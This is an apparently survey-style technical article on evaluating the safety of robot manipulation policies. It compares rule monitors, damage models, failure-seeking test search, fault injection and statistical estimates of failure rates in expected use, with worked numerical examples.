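In a finite recording, a rule that a released cup must eventually come to rest can fail only at the last step, so a cup that rolled around for a minute would pass if it stopped by then. Huang and colleagues therefore give the robot a deadline of 100 steps, or five seconds.

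### One rule in its monitor

The rule for a stable grasp is

□(ObjGrasped → (StableGrasp U ObjReleased)).

In words, once the robot has grasped an object, the grasp must stay stable until the robot releases it. SafeManip translates the rule into a monitor, a small machine that reads the predicates at each step and moves between three states. Suppose a robot carries a bottle:

| Step | Event | State of the monitor |
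|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gripper is empty | No obligation |
| 2 | The gripper closes on the bottle | Waiting for release |
| 3 | The robot lifts the bottle | Waiting for release |
| 4 | The bottle slips | Violated |
| 5 | The gripper regains a firm hold | Violated |
| 6 | The robot puts the bottle down | Violated |

In pure LTLf, the monitor can never leave the last state, because the whole run has broken the rule. It would miss a second slip and could not distinguish a brief slip from a long one. Huang and colleagues therefore pair each rule with a recovery condition, which is met here when the robot either holds the object firmly again or no longer holds it. The monitor then resets at step 5, having recorded one violation that lasted one step.

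The formula also gives wrong results if the software applies it literally. A run that ends while the robot is still holding the bottle correctly would fail, because no release occurred. A bottle that slid out of the gripper and landed on the table might pass, because the fall looks like a release. SafeManip avoids both errors with two separate rules. The first requires only that the object does not slip while the robot holds it, and uses a "weak until", which does not require a release. The second requires that when a grasp ends, the gripper was opening or the object already had support.

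Even so, the first rule misses slow slips. It counts a slip only if the object shifts by at least 3 cm, or turns by at least 0.3 radians (17 degrees), from one step to the next. At 20 steps a second, 3 cm per step is 60 cm/s. A bottle that slides through the fingers at 20 cm/s therefore breaks no rule unless it falls out, which breaks the second rule.

### Violations per opportunity

To compare policies, Huang and colleagues count triggered events, the moments at which a rule starts to apply, such as the start of a grasp. For each rule they report violations per triggered event and unsafe timesteps per triggered event. A small invented example shows why they divide:

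| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Grasps | 2 | 20 |
| Violations | 1 | 4 |
| Unsafe timesteps | 30 | 40 |
| Violations per grasp | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe timesteps per grasp | 15 | 2 |

Robot B's raw count is four times as high as robot A's, but robot B did ten times as much work and was safer per object handled. A robot that never moved would have the best possible raw count. Its ratio would be undefined, which is more accurate because it handled no objects.

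Dividing slips by the number of grasps can also make a clumsy robot look better than it is. A robot that needs ten grasps to pick up one glass and lets it slip once scores 0.1, the same as a robot that picks up ten glasses and lets one slip. This matters because failing policies bump into things and retry. Across the policies that Huang and colleagues tested, the number of triggered events per run fell steeply as the success rate rose, with a correlation of −0.97. The owner of the glass would care about slips per completed task and about how often the task comes up in normal use, which neither measure includes.

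### Seven policies in two simulators

Huang and colleagues tested seven policies, most of them vision-language-action models (VLAs), on 40 tabletop tasks in the LIBERO simulator. They also tested five of the policies on 50 kitchen tasks in RoboCasa365. They ran each policy 50 times per task, for 2,000 runs per policy in LIBERO and 2,500 in RoboCasa365.

On LIBERO, policies that succeeded more often also broke fewer rules per triggered event, with a correlation of −0.99. On RoboCasa365, the correlation was +0.66, which would mean that better policies are less safe, but with only five policies it is not statistically significant and may be due to chance. Huang and colleagues describe the most capable policies as often the least safe per opportunity, which is a stronger claim than this correlation supports.

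A comparison within one model is better evidence that a robot can become more skilled without becoming safer. Huang and colleagues evaluated three versions of GR00T N1.5, a VLA from NVIDIA, that differ only in their training. The success rate rose from 17.8% to 54.7%, while violations per triggered event stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. The overall violation rate was stable partly because two categories, collisions and unsafe conditions at the start of an action, supplied 88% of the events and hardly changed. Meanwhile, grasp violations fell from 0.044 to 0.025 per event, and violations of containment, such as food that misses the bowl, rose from 0.038 to 0.082. Neither change is visible in the overall rate, which also counts a scraped cupboard and a contaminated plate equally.

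On RoboCasa365, the risk per event rose with task length, from about 0.03 for tasks with a single action to about 0.075 for the longest. This ratio already accounts for the extra opportunities for error in longer tasks, so the policies also handled each opportunity worse in those tasks. Failed runs had between 1.7 and 7 times the risk per event of successful ones. But in plating and serving tasks, even the successful runs had about 0.10 violations per event, compared with 0.06 for all runs.

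Huang and colleagues attribute violations of the cross-contamination rule to the benchmark rather than the policy. The rule produced more than one violation per triggered event because RoboCasa365 has no washing action. Once the robot has touched raw food, which some tasks require, it can break the rule repeatedly by touching clean things.

Dividing by events also made less difference than the example of the two robots suggests. Huang and colleagues ranked the policies by violations per event and by the share of checks with any violation, and the two rankings matched on both simulators.

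### Checks on the monitor

If the rules were too strict, the monitor would also flag people who control the robot carefully. Huang and colleagues ran it on human demonstrations of the same tasks. It reported a violation in 0.73% of the rule checks on RoboCasa365 and 0.10% on LIBERO, compared with 6.6% and 0.8% for the policies. A reviewer then watched all 81 flagged cases and 19 that the monitor had passed, and agreed with the monitor's result every time.

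This is good evidence that the monitor raises few false alarms, but weaker evidence that it misses few violations. Even if the 19 passed cases were a random sample, zero errors among them would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%. The demonstrations are also tidy, and a policy may fail in ways that no human operator does.

Huang and colleagues also varied seven thresholds one at a time. Varying six of them changed no verdicts. The seventh limits how long the robot may touch something it should not. Agreement with the reviewer was complete up to the chosen limit of 20 steps, but fell to 75% at 40 steps. Like the audit, these tests are limited because the reviewed cases came from demonstrations in which little went wrong.

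A more serious problem with the 20-step allowance is that it lets a forbidden contact last for a full second, and the collision rule sets no limit on force. A robot arm can smash a wineglass in much less than a second.

### Damage as lost health

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, measure how hard. Their software gives every object, and the robot itself, a health value that starts at 100 and falls as damage accumulates. An object with several parts is only as healthy as its worst part. Mechanical damage depends on the contact forces, which the software splits into two components:

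load = α × F∥ + β × F⊥

damage per step = Λ × (load − threshold), or 0 if the load is below the threshold

F∥ is the force along the direction in which the object accelerates, as in a knock or a drop. F⊥ is the remaining force, which dominates when the robot squeezes an object or presses it against a surface. The weights α and β represent the object's sensitivity to each force, and Λ sets how fast the object loses health once the load passes the threshold.

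Suppose the robot knocks against several objects with F∥ = 40 N and F⊥ = 30 N. With the parameters that Balaji and colleagues chose, one step of this contact has the following effects:

| Object | Load | Threshold | Λ | Health lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wineglass | 40 + 0.5 × 30 = 55 | 15 | 100 | 100 (all of it) |
| Plate | 40 + 0.5 × 30 = 55 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Coffee cup | 40 + 0.5 × 30 = 55 | 150 | 1 | 0 |
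| Box of crackers | 0.1 × 40 + 0.8 × 30 = 28 | 200 | 1 | 0 |

A load of 15 leaves the wineglass intact, but a load of 16 destroys it in a single step. Sturdier objects accumulate damage gradually. Because the formula has no term for the length of a step, a simulator that took twice as many steps per second would double the damage from the same steady squeeze, unless someone adjusted Λ.

Heat and liquid damage work the same way. A laptop begins to lose health above 50 degrees, or when more than 20 simulated water particles touch it. Of the two simulators that Balaji and colleagues used, only OmniGibson tracks temperature and liquids, so the RoboCasa version covers only mechanical damage.

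Balaji and colleagues tested a GR00T model on eight tasks, with 30 runs of each and no extra training. A run counted as safe only if the software recorded no damage. The model opened a microwave door in 92% of runs but did so safely in only 4%. It turned on a stove in 88% of runs and did so safely in 8%. On the four tasks in RoboCasa, it averaged 73% success and 18% safe success, while another VLA, π0, reached 17.5% and 0%. These gaps depend on the damage thresholds, including the one for the robot's own arm, which also loses health when it presses too hard against a door or a knob. A low safe rate may therefore reflect damage to the robot as well as to the kitchen.

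The training experiments make it more plausible that the health value measures something real. A policy rewarded for getting a plate to its target learned to drop it, because that was the fastest way to get it down, and almost none of the policy's runs were safe. When training also penalized damage, more than 80% of runs were safe.

Balaji and colleagues also tested two kinds of policies on a real robot arm, with 20 trials for each kind. The arm had to put a cereal box on a shelf among fragile objects and pour water near a laptop. The first kind learned from demonstrations that people recorded without seeing health values. The second learned from a larger set, from which the researchers had removed every episode in which an object's health fell below 95. Unsafe behavior, such as toppling a bottle or wetting the laptop, occurred in 75% of trials with the first kind and 15% with the second,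 while task success was about equal (70% and 75%). Simulated damage thus helped prevent visible accidents in the real world. The experiment did not test whether 50 points of lost health correspond to any particular amount of real damage.

### Thresholds from material data

The parameters in the wineglass example are estimates that people entered by hand. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that language models could supply the values. Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *ManiPhysicsBench*, object that such criteria are not firmly based on the objects' physical properties and ignore where the robot grips. They instead calculate a separate threshold for each grasp. They collected shapes for 91 objects, along with published measurements of the materials, such as the tensile strength of eggshell. After a simulated run, a physics solver takes the points where the gripper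 touched the object, raises the force until the object would crack or deform, and compares that value with the force the robot used. Their eggshell model predicted the breaking loads in published tests to within 8–21%.

Park and colleagues tested ten public policies on six delicate objects in one simulator. The policies completed 48% of the runs but kept the object intact in only 13.5%. For eggs, the figures were 45% and 0.8%. The main reason seems to be that most grippers were either fully open or fully closed, whatever the object. This matches training data that often records only "open" or "closed".

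Where the gripper held the object also mattered. In this simulator, 7% of successful runs left a small plastic portion cup undamaged, compared with 57% in another simulator, where a different robot performed the tasks. Park and colleagues explain this by a damage threshold that depends strongly on where the gripper holds the cup, which a single hand-set threshold per cup would not capture. Their method is more rigorous than the health model for the egg in the gripper, but it covers only squeezing between two fingers, not drops or knocks, so it does not apply to the egg that rolls off the counter. They have not yet checked its predictions with real objects.

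### Safety by inaction

Most robot benchmarks were not designed with safety in mind, so a safety monitor added later may have little to check. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 200 household tasks built around safety rules. In each task, a robot can succeed unsafely or fail safely. For example, one task is to close a jar and carry it to a target, and its rule is that the jar must stay on the table until it is closed. The rule uses the weak sense of "until", which does not require the jar ever to be closed, so a robot that leaves the open jar on the table fails the task without breaking the rule.

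That choice creates a loophole, because a robot that does nothing is perfectly safe. Peng and colleagues close it by recording whether the robot ever touched an object that matters for the task, which they call engagement. Three policies without special training appeared safe in 78–83% of runs but hardly ever completed a task. Among the runs in which they did touch a relevant object, 30–54% broke a rule. The two views are linked by

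share of runs with a violation = share of engaged runs × share of engaged runs with a violation.

Before training on these tasks, π0 acted in 56% of runs and broke a rule in 30% of those, or about 17% of all runs. After training on safe demonstrations, it acted in 96% of runs and broke a rule in 25% of those, or 24% of all runs. The policy was safer when it acted, but it broke rules in more runs because it acted in almost all of them. SafeManip removes this same distortion by counting events, but here it occurs at the level of whole runs. Four policies trained on safe demonstrations still broke a rule in 6–21% of their successful runs.

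Peng and colleagues also compared the simulator with a real robot on two tasks. They tested three policies on each task in ordinary and altered scenes, which gave twelve combinations with 30 runs each in simulation and in reality. The success rates in simulation agreed well with those on the real robot, with a correlation of 0.91, but the violation rates did not, with a correlation of only 0.09.

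In one task, the robot had to fetch an object from among crowded tableware. After the researchers moved the objects or changed the target's appearance, the three policies together broke a rule in 53 of 90 real runs but in none of the 90 simulated ones. The simulated physics may have led to fewer violations than real physics would. The scoring also differed, because a person judged the real runs by eye, while the simulator counted an object as knocked over only when it tilted by more than 45 degrees. Either way, a developer relying on the simulator would have found no safety problem in this task.

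### What the tester still has to supply

Someone has to write the rules and choose the limits, and Huang and colleagues explain how they chose theirs. They derived the five-step minimum for a grasp from measurements in which noise lasted one or two steps and genuine stability lasted seven or more. They found no such gap for the contact tolerance, so they used the 90th percentile of measured contact times. They set the speed and distance limits to suit the simulated robot and checked them by watching runs. These choices are reasonable, but another team could make different ones and reach different verdicts about the same policy.

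A monitor also detects only what its designers thought to include. None of the four benchmarks has a rule or a damage model for injury to people. OopsieVerse gives the wineglass and the laptop 100 points of health each, although the laptop is far more expensive and only the wineglass leaves sharp fragments. A home robot would need these rules in addition to limits on distance and contact force.

The safety rules also require perfect knowledge of the scene. SafeManip reads exact positions, contacts and shapes from the simulator, which the policy never receives. In a real kitchen, a monitor would have only camera images and perhaps some force readings, so it would sometimes mistake a firm grasp for a loose one. Huang and colleagues call this the main obstacle to using their rules on real robots, and say that developers would have to measure how much the errors matter. Until then, developers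 may have to judge real runs by eye, as Peng and colleagues did.

The greatest limitation of these tools for choosing tests is that they all score runs that someone else has selected. SafeManip used existing lists of tasks. Peng and colleagues prepared 1,000 scenarios in advance by changing the wording, the background, the position of the objects or the appearance of the target, one at a time. A search program could use the scores to decide what to try next, but a rule only shows whether a run broke it. No run broke a rule in the simulated tableware task, so the results would have given the program no basis for choosing the next test.

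Damage is a better guide once it occurs, and the policy that learned not to drop plates shows that a program can learn from it. A search for failures could presumably use the same signal by seeking damage instead of avoiding it. Below the damage threshold, the signal is again constant. A wineglass under a load of 14 has the same full health as an untouched one, so the tester can distinguish them only by also recording how close the load came to the limit.

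The counts of triggered events help a little with choosing scenarios. On LIBERO, six of SafeManip's 20 rules never applied, because the scenes contain no raw food, taps or push buttons. A tester can see from this which kinds of scenes to add, but not which arrangement of objects would make a policy fail.

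## The case for searching for policy failures

A third approach is to run the policy on different arrangements of objects, record which runs fail, and have a program use that record to choose the next test. This requires no formula for danger. It seems well suited to learned policies because their weaknesses are hard to guess. A policy might lift a can from the left side of a table but miss the same can on the right because of a gap in its training data that no measurement of the scene would reveal.

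### Random scenes

*VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presented one of the first programs that generate test scenes for VLAs. The program varies ten properties of a scene: the type, position and orientation of the object the robot has to handle; the same three properties of the surrounding objects; the number of surrounding objects; the brightness of the light; and the position and angle of the camera. It picks values at random and rejects impossible tasks, such as putting an apple into a drinks can.

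Wang and colleagues randomly generated 18,604 scenes for four tasks and tested seven models in 78,604 simulated runs. This took more than 580 hours of computing, or about 27 seconds per run. The models did worse with more clutter, changed lighting or camera angles, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Newer tools guide the choice of scenes, because random testing wastes runs when a policy fails only in a few corners of the table.

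### Learning where the policy fails

Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, describe such a tool. It works in a loop:

1. The program generates a set of random candidate scenes. Each consists of an object, its position and its orientation.
2. For each candidate, it calculates the distance to the most similar scene tested so far. In the first few tests, it runs the candidate for which this distance is greatest.
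3. It records whether the policy succeeded.
4. Once the record contains at least one success and one failure, the program trains a classifier to predict from the scene whether the policy will fail.
5. From then on, it chooses candidates by both predicted failure and distance, and retrains the classifier after every run.

The second step on its own is adaptive random testing, an established software testing technique. Failures tend to cluster, so a policy that handled one scene well will probably also handle very similar scenes well.

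Kanwal and colleagues tried two ways of combining distance with prediction. The sorting version goes through the candidates from the most to the least distant and runs the first one that the classifier expects to fail. The weighted version gives each candidate a score:

score = α × failure probability + (1 − α) × normalised distance

The normalised distance is 0 for the candidate closest to an earlier test and 1 for the one farthest away. The weight α is the number of the current test divided by the total number of tests, up to a maximum of 0.85. The program therefore explores at first and later concentrates on likely failures. Suppose it has a budget of 200 tests and two candidates:

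| | Scene A | Scene B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Normalised distance | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Score at test 100 (α = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Score at test 180 (α = 0.85) | 0.71 | 0.48 |

Halfway through, the program selects the unfamiliar scene B. Near the end, it instead selects scene A, which resembles earlier tests but will probably make the policy fail.

### How much the guidance helps

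The experiment covered four VLAs and one simulated task, picking up an object. Kanwal and colleagues chose this task because VLAs are comparatively good at it, which makes failures harder to find. There were seven objects, including a drinks can, a carrot and a sponge, and the program could place them anywhere in an area of 45 by 40 cm. Each method ran 200 tests per model, and the researchers repeated this ten times. The median failure rates were:

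| Model | Random scenes | Distance only | Sorting version | Weighted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% | 62.8% |
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% | 59.6% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 68.8% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 97.5% |

(Both guided versions in the table use a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees.)

GR00T-N1.6's success rate fell from 64.4% to 34.7% with the sorting version. Only the tests had changed, so the lower figure doesn't measure how often the robot would fail in use. The sorting version gives a developer about 131 failures to study instead of 71 for the same number of runs.

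Nearly all of this benefit comes from the classifier. Distance alone added at most 1.5 percentage points, probably because 200 random positions already cover such a small area fairly well. On GR00T-N1.6, a single decision tree reached a failure rate of 64.8%, almost as high as the forest's. So the failures must follow a fairly simple pattern in the object, its position and its orientation, although nobody could have known it before running the policy.

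A method that finds more failures can be finding the same failure many times. On GR00T-N1.6, random testing produced at least one failure for 95.7% of the objects, the sorting version for 84.8%, and the weighted version for 97.1%. A developer cataloging failures may learn more from the first failure with a spoon than from the fortieth with a can, and would then prefer the weighted version even though it finds slightly fewer failures in total.

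OpenVLA failed nearly every test, regardless of how the scenes were chosen. Kanwal and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to use a sophisticated search on such a weak model. Such a search becomes useful only once a policy works most of the time.

### Predicting failures from the training data

The classifier needs data from some runs before it can predict anything. In *VLAMotor*, Liao, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to predict failures without running the tests first. They generate candidate tests with VLATest and, for each candidate, find the training examples whose internal representations in the model are most similar to its own. They compare the action the model proposes for the candidate with the actions recorded in those examples.

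For models that output continuous movements, the support for an action is a weighted average of its similarity to the recorded actions, and the uncertainty is the negative logarithm of the support. Suppose two training examples are equally close to a candidate. If the proposed action matches one recorded action perfectly (similarity 1) and barely matches the other (0.1), the support is 0.55 and the uncertainty is 0.6. If it barely matches either (0.1 for both), the support is 0.1 and the uncertainty is 2.3. The program selects the most uncertain candidates and removes near-duplicates.

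The formula's weights are relative, so the uncertainty stays the same if all the nearest examples move away by the same amount. It therefore differs slightly from the distance between a test and the training data, which is what Liao and colleagues say it measures. A very strange scene gets a low score if the model happens to act as it did in the nearest examples.

In a direct comparison on two models and four tasks, 90.4% of VLAMotor's 800 tests ended in failure, compared with 83.6% of VLATest's. The gain of about seven points is modest, but VLATest's random scenes had left little room for improvement. VLAMotor's tests also covered more of the workspace. The paper's headline figure of 92.3% includes a third model, which VLATest does not support.

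Liao and colleagues also used the failures for training. A second program worked out how the robot could have completed the failed tasks, and they trained the models further on the corrected runs. On a real arm, the original π0.5 failed all 80 tests, while the retrained version passed 46. This shows that simulated failures can help improve a policy. The result is less informative about the selection of tests, since a model that fails every test may be poorly adapted to the robot, which almost any set of tests would have revealed.

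### Breaking something on purpose

A robot can fail because of a cluttered table or dim light, but also because of faults in the system itself, such as a frozen camera, a lagging motor or a slipping gripper. Fault injection means introducing such faults deliberately to see how the system responds.

*EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) injects eight kinds of fault into simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The program can hide the target in the camera image, delete it from the instruction, or swap two objects in the instruction. It can also shift an object, change its friction, override the gripper, delay one arm, or make one arm let go too early during a handover to the other. For each run, the software checks separately whether the fault occurred, whether the policy encountered the resulting problem, whether the robot broke a safety rule, and whether it completed the task.

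The main comparison used six tasks and two policies, with 600 tests for each way of choosing faults:

| Choice of faults | Valid tests | Broke a safety rule | Broke a rule but completed the task | Distinct patterns of violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAST | 515 | 182 | 82 | 27 |
| Random, from the applicable faults | 546 | 197 | 93 | 39 |
| Always the first applicable fault | 600 | 248 | 106 | 8 |

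EAST generated tests for all 74 possible combinations of task, policy and fault in each of five repetitions, while random choice covered 59 to 63 of them. But random choice found slightly more violations and clearly more kinds of violation. Tian and colleagues fix all their tests in advance, so the program cannot use one violation to guide the search for the next.

They also report no violations in 600 runs without a fault. But EAST records a safety failure only after the policy has encountered an injected problem, so this result does not show that the policies are safe under normal conditions. Some faults also leave the policy little chance of avoiding a violation. In an earlier experiment, all 200 runs with an early release broke a safety rule, presumably because the release is itself the unsafe act.

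In a smaller study, *Alpha*, Joy (2026) examined which part of the system causes failures by comparing a language model with a fixed script as planners for a simulated arm moving a block. Each planner completed 75 runs, some of them with outdated sensor data, a slipping grip, targets out of reach or a corrupted plan. Both planners succeeded in the same 33 of the 60 runs without corrupted plans. Joy concludes that the other 27 failed because of the physical faults and not the language model's reasoning. The experiment almost guaranteed matching results, since both planners executed the same steps and the same random seeds determined when the grip slipped. The corrupted plans stopped the language model in all 15 runs but never affected the script, which does not pass its plan along as text.

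Without the comparison to the script, the language model's overall success rate of 44% might have looked like the result of poor planning. A search for policy failures could use a similar check to exclude scenes in which no controller could succeed.

### Who decides that a run failed

All of these methods need a test oracle, which is the software-testing term for whatever decides whether each run passed or failed. In simulation, the oracle is usually a short program that checks the final state. For picking up an object, it might require the robot to lift the object by at least 2 cm for five consecutive frames. Someone has to write such a check for each task, and a robot can pass it even if it knocks over a glass on the way.

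In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) test a policy without defining success. They run it twice with slightly different inputs and compare the gripper's paths. The path should stay about the same if they replace "pick" with "grab", add an irrelevant object, or change the brightness. It should change if they move the target object or tell the robot not to pick it up. They measure the difference between paths with the Fréchet distance, which is roughly the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path while a dog walks the other, if neither turns back.

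They started from 1,864 runs that the ordinary check had passed, and made five altered versions of each. How many additional problems the comparison found depended on how far apart the paths could be:

| Threshold | Found by the ordinary check only | By both | By comparing paths only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 640 | 3,655 | 3,527 |
| 0.2 m | 1,776 | 2,519 | 1,991 |
| 0.3 m | 2,877 | 1,418 | 882 |

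Valle and colleagues set these thresholds at around the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis, so one would expect about 80%, 50% and 20% of pairs to exceed them. The actual shares of violations were 77%, 48% and 25%, so the totals mostly reflect the choice of threshold. A violation is also not necessarily a mistake. A robot that detours 15 cm around a newly added glass breaks the strictest rule, but the detour may be sensible.

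The types of failures are more informative than their number. Two experts described a sample of 192 failures, and comparing paths had revealed collisions, jerky movements and unstable control that the ordinary check tended to miss. These problems matter more for safety than whether the object ended up 2 cm above the table.

A general-purpose AI model could also judge a run from video. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,032 simulated videos, half of which showed failures. In the pick-up videos, GPT-4.1 recognised only 54% of the successful runs, while Gemini recognised 84%. However, only 61% of the runs that Gemini called successful were, compared with 78% for GPT-4.1. These figures imply that Gemini judged about 54% of the failed runs successful, and GPT-4.1 about 16%. A search based on Gemini's verdicts would therefore miss more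 than half of the failures it produced, and one based on GPT-4.1's would be guided by many successful runs mislabelled as failures.

Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well be more accurate, but the same kinds of mistakes are still worth checking for. The models often missed slight collisions, unstable grasps and brief losses of control, and they gave too much weight to how the run ended. Their confidence was almost as high when they were wrong as when they were right, so a tester could not use it to decide which videos a person should review.

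### Failed tasks and dangerous ones

The main objection to this approach is that failing to lift a can is rarely dangerous. In Joy's experiment, the language model's 42 failures included 15 in which the robot never moved because the plan was invalid and 12 in which the grip slipped. A search for failures would count all 27 of these runs as finds, but Joy's monitor recorded no safety incident in any of them. However, the monitor counts only very forceful contacts and objects that leave the work area.

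A more serious problem is that a robot can behave dangerously and still complete its task. Across the three ways of choosing faults that Tian and colleagues compared, 627 runs broke a safety rule, and the robot completed the task in 281 of them (45%). A classifier that learns only from task failures would label those 281 runs as successes and steer the search away from similar scenes.

How much this matters depends on what counts as a safety violation. In the example that Tian and colleagues describe in detail, the robot committed a violation by releasing a container more than a few centimetres from the right place on a plate, which poses little danger. Failure and danger also overlap to some extent, since failed runs in the SafeManip experiments broke more rules per opportunity than successful ones. A search for failures should therefore find more hazards than random testing would, but it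 will miss those that occur when the robot completes its task.

The best argument for the approach is that a policy's weaknesses cannot be determined from the geometry of the scene. Kanwal and colleagues tested four models on random scenes from the same generator, and the failure rates ranged from 36% to 95%. A danger score calculated from the scene alone would be the same for all four, so it could be used to identify a knife next to someone's hand as a hazard, but not to predict which policy is likely to fumble the knife.

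This suggests keeping the search but looking for safety violations instead of task failures. Huck and colleagues already search for safety violations directly by varying worker behavior, and Adigun and colleagues do so by varying the robot's surroundings. Tian and colleagues also mention red-teaming studies, which look for inputs that make robots behave unsafely. The loop that Kanwal and colleagues use needs only a yes-or-no result for each run, so a tester could replace "failed the task" with "broke a safety rule" and leave the rest unchanged.

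Violations may be much rarer than failures, which would make them harder to search for. Training the classifier requires at least one example of each result. With GR00T-N1.6's failure rate of 36%, random testing produces the first failure after about three tests on average. If only 2% of runs broke a safety rule, the first violation would take about 50 tests, a quarter of the budget, and a classifier can learn very little from one example. Simulation makes a larger budget practical, since 2,000 runs at 27 seconds each take about 15 hours.

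Alternatively, the tester could keep learning from ordinary failures and multiply the predicted probability of failure by the harm it would do. If a dropped knife counts ten times as much as a dropped sponge, a knife scene with a failure probability of 0.3 scores 3, and a sponge scene with a probability of 0.8 scores 0.8. This would direct the search towards dangerous failures from the first prediction, but someone has to choose the factor of ten, so the search would again depend on a hand-made danger score.

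## The case for estimating failure rates in expected use

A failure rate measured on random scenes, or on scenes chosen by a guided search, doesn't show how often a robot would drop things at home, because neither set reflects what happens there. A fourth approach is to estimate the probability of harm in actual use, which its proponents consider necessary for a safety claim. Difficult tests help developers find defects, but even thousands of them don't yield this probability unless developers also know how often the tested situations occur.

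### Failure per scenario

Software engineers describe expected use with an operational profile, a probability distribution over the inputs a program will receive. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) applies the idea to automated vehicles, where the profile adds the frequency of each condition to the operational design domain (ODD). The paper defines the probability of failure per scenario (pfs) as the chance that the vehicle fails in a scenario drawn at random from this profile. The assessor decides whether "failure" means a crash, a near miss or something else.

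If a catalog divides all scenarios into n types that do not overlap, then

pfs = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + pₙθₙ

where pᵢ is the share of type i in actual use and θᵢ is the probability of failure within that type. Test miles on public roads sample from the profile automatically, because traffic supplies each type in its natural proportion. A tester who works through a catalog has to supply the shares separately.

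Catalog tests are supposed to make up for this by finding defects faster, but Zhao and colleagues show that they don't always. Suppose a system has a single defect that causes failure in a share q of scenarios in use, and the developer fixes it as soon as a test reveals it. After t random tests, the expected pfs is q(1 − q)ᵗ, since the defect survives only if every test misses it. If each directed test reveals the defect with probability d, the expected pfs is q(1 − d)ᵗ, which is lower only if d is greater than q.

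For example, a developer might split 1,000 tests equally among 20 scenario types when only one type triggers the defect. That type gets 50 tests. If it makes up 0.5% of use, random testing would try it about 5 times, so the equal split is more likely to find the defect. If it makes up 30% of use, random testing would try it about 300 times and is more likely to find the defect. This assumes that both methods choose tests equally well within a type, but a guided search can choose them better than random testing does.

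Ordinary situations matter on the road too. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which no unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior preceded over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes. Unusual conditions could still be more dangerous per mile, since vehicles spend far less time in them.

### Exposure, failure probability and severity

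The pfs counts a broken plate and a scalded child equally if both qualify as failures. To compare them, a developer has to add severity:

risk = sum over all scenario types of (exposure × failure probability × severity)

An invented household robot that carries out 5,000 tasks a year shows the effect:

| | Putting away crockery | Carrying a full kettle past a small child |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (times a year) | 4,900 | 100 |
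| Failure probability | 1% | 0.1% |
| Failures a year | 49 | 0.1 |
| Severity (points per failure) | 1 | 1,000 |
| Risk (points a year) | 49 | 100 |

The robot breaks crockery about once a week and scalds a child with the kettle about once in ten years, yet the scalding accounts for two thirds of the risk. Broken crockery accounts for almost all of the pfs of 0.98%. Halving the number of breakages would therefore nearly halve the pfs but reduce the risk by only a sixth.

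The ranking depends on the severity scores. If a scald counted for less than 490 broken plates, broken plates would rank above scalds. A developer who finds this weighting indefensible can report a separate failure rate for each kind of harm, which still requires the exposure and the failure probability. Huang and colleagues count violations per triggered event, which could supply the failure probability if someone also knew how often the event occurs in use.

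### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the robot carries the kettle 300 times without spilling. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If a robot completes n trials without a spill, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability is roughly 3/n. A robot with a failure probability above this bound would spill at least once in more than 95% of such test series. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives bounds of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50.

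With 100 kettle trips a year, a 1% bound allows one scald a year in every home. Showing that the failure probability is below the 0.1% in the table would take about 3,000 trials without a spill.

The calculation also requires independent trials under the conditions of use. *Physical AI* warns that shared setups, shared operators or continuous operation may make robot trials correlated. If the 300 trials consisted of 10 in each of 30 kitchens, and the result depended entirely on the kitchen, they would count as only 30 independent trials, and the bound would rise to 9.5%.

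### Testing critical scenes more often

Tests drawn from the profile would seldom include the kettle. Of 10,000 simulated tasks in natural proportions, 200 would involve it, and the expected number of spills would be 0.2. Importance sampling solves this by drawing critical scenes more often and then giving each result a weight:

weight = probability of the scene in use ÷ probability of the scene in the test

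Suppose half of the 10,000 tests involve the kettle and half involve crockery. The kettle's weight is then 0.02 ÷ 0.5 = 0.04, and the weight for crockery is 0.98 ÷ 0.5 = 1.96. If the robot spills 5 times and breaks 50 plates, the estimated pfs is

(5 × 0.04 + 50 × 1.96) ÷ 10,000 = 0.98%,

the same as before, whereas the raw failure rate of 0.55% would be wrong. The tester now also has five spills from which to estimate the more serious risk.

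Liu and colleagues use this method in a driving test. They build simulated traffic from recordings of ordinary driving, make dangerous maneuvers by other vehicles more frequent, and reweight the results to obtain a crash rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes the same kind of test. It defines the criticality of a maneuver as how often drivers make it multiplied by the estimated chance that it causes a crash, whereas time to collision does not include how often the maneuver occurs.

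The test distribution mixes natural behavior with behavior chosen for its criticality, which limits the weights. If a share ε of the tests comes from the natural distribution, no scene's weight can exceed 1/ε. With a share of 10%, for example, the maximum weight is 10.

In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often a real robot arm fails to put a banana on a plate. They trained a small model on 99 runs to predict failure from the objects' positions, and used its scores to select 50 test scenes. After reweighting, the estimated failure rate was 11.2% for the original policy and 3.7% for their improved system.

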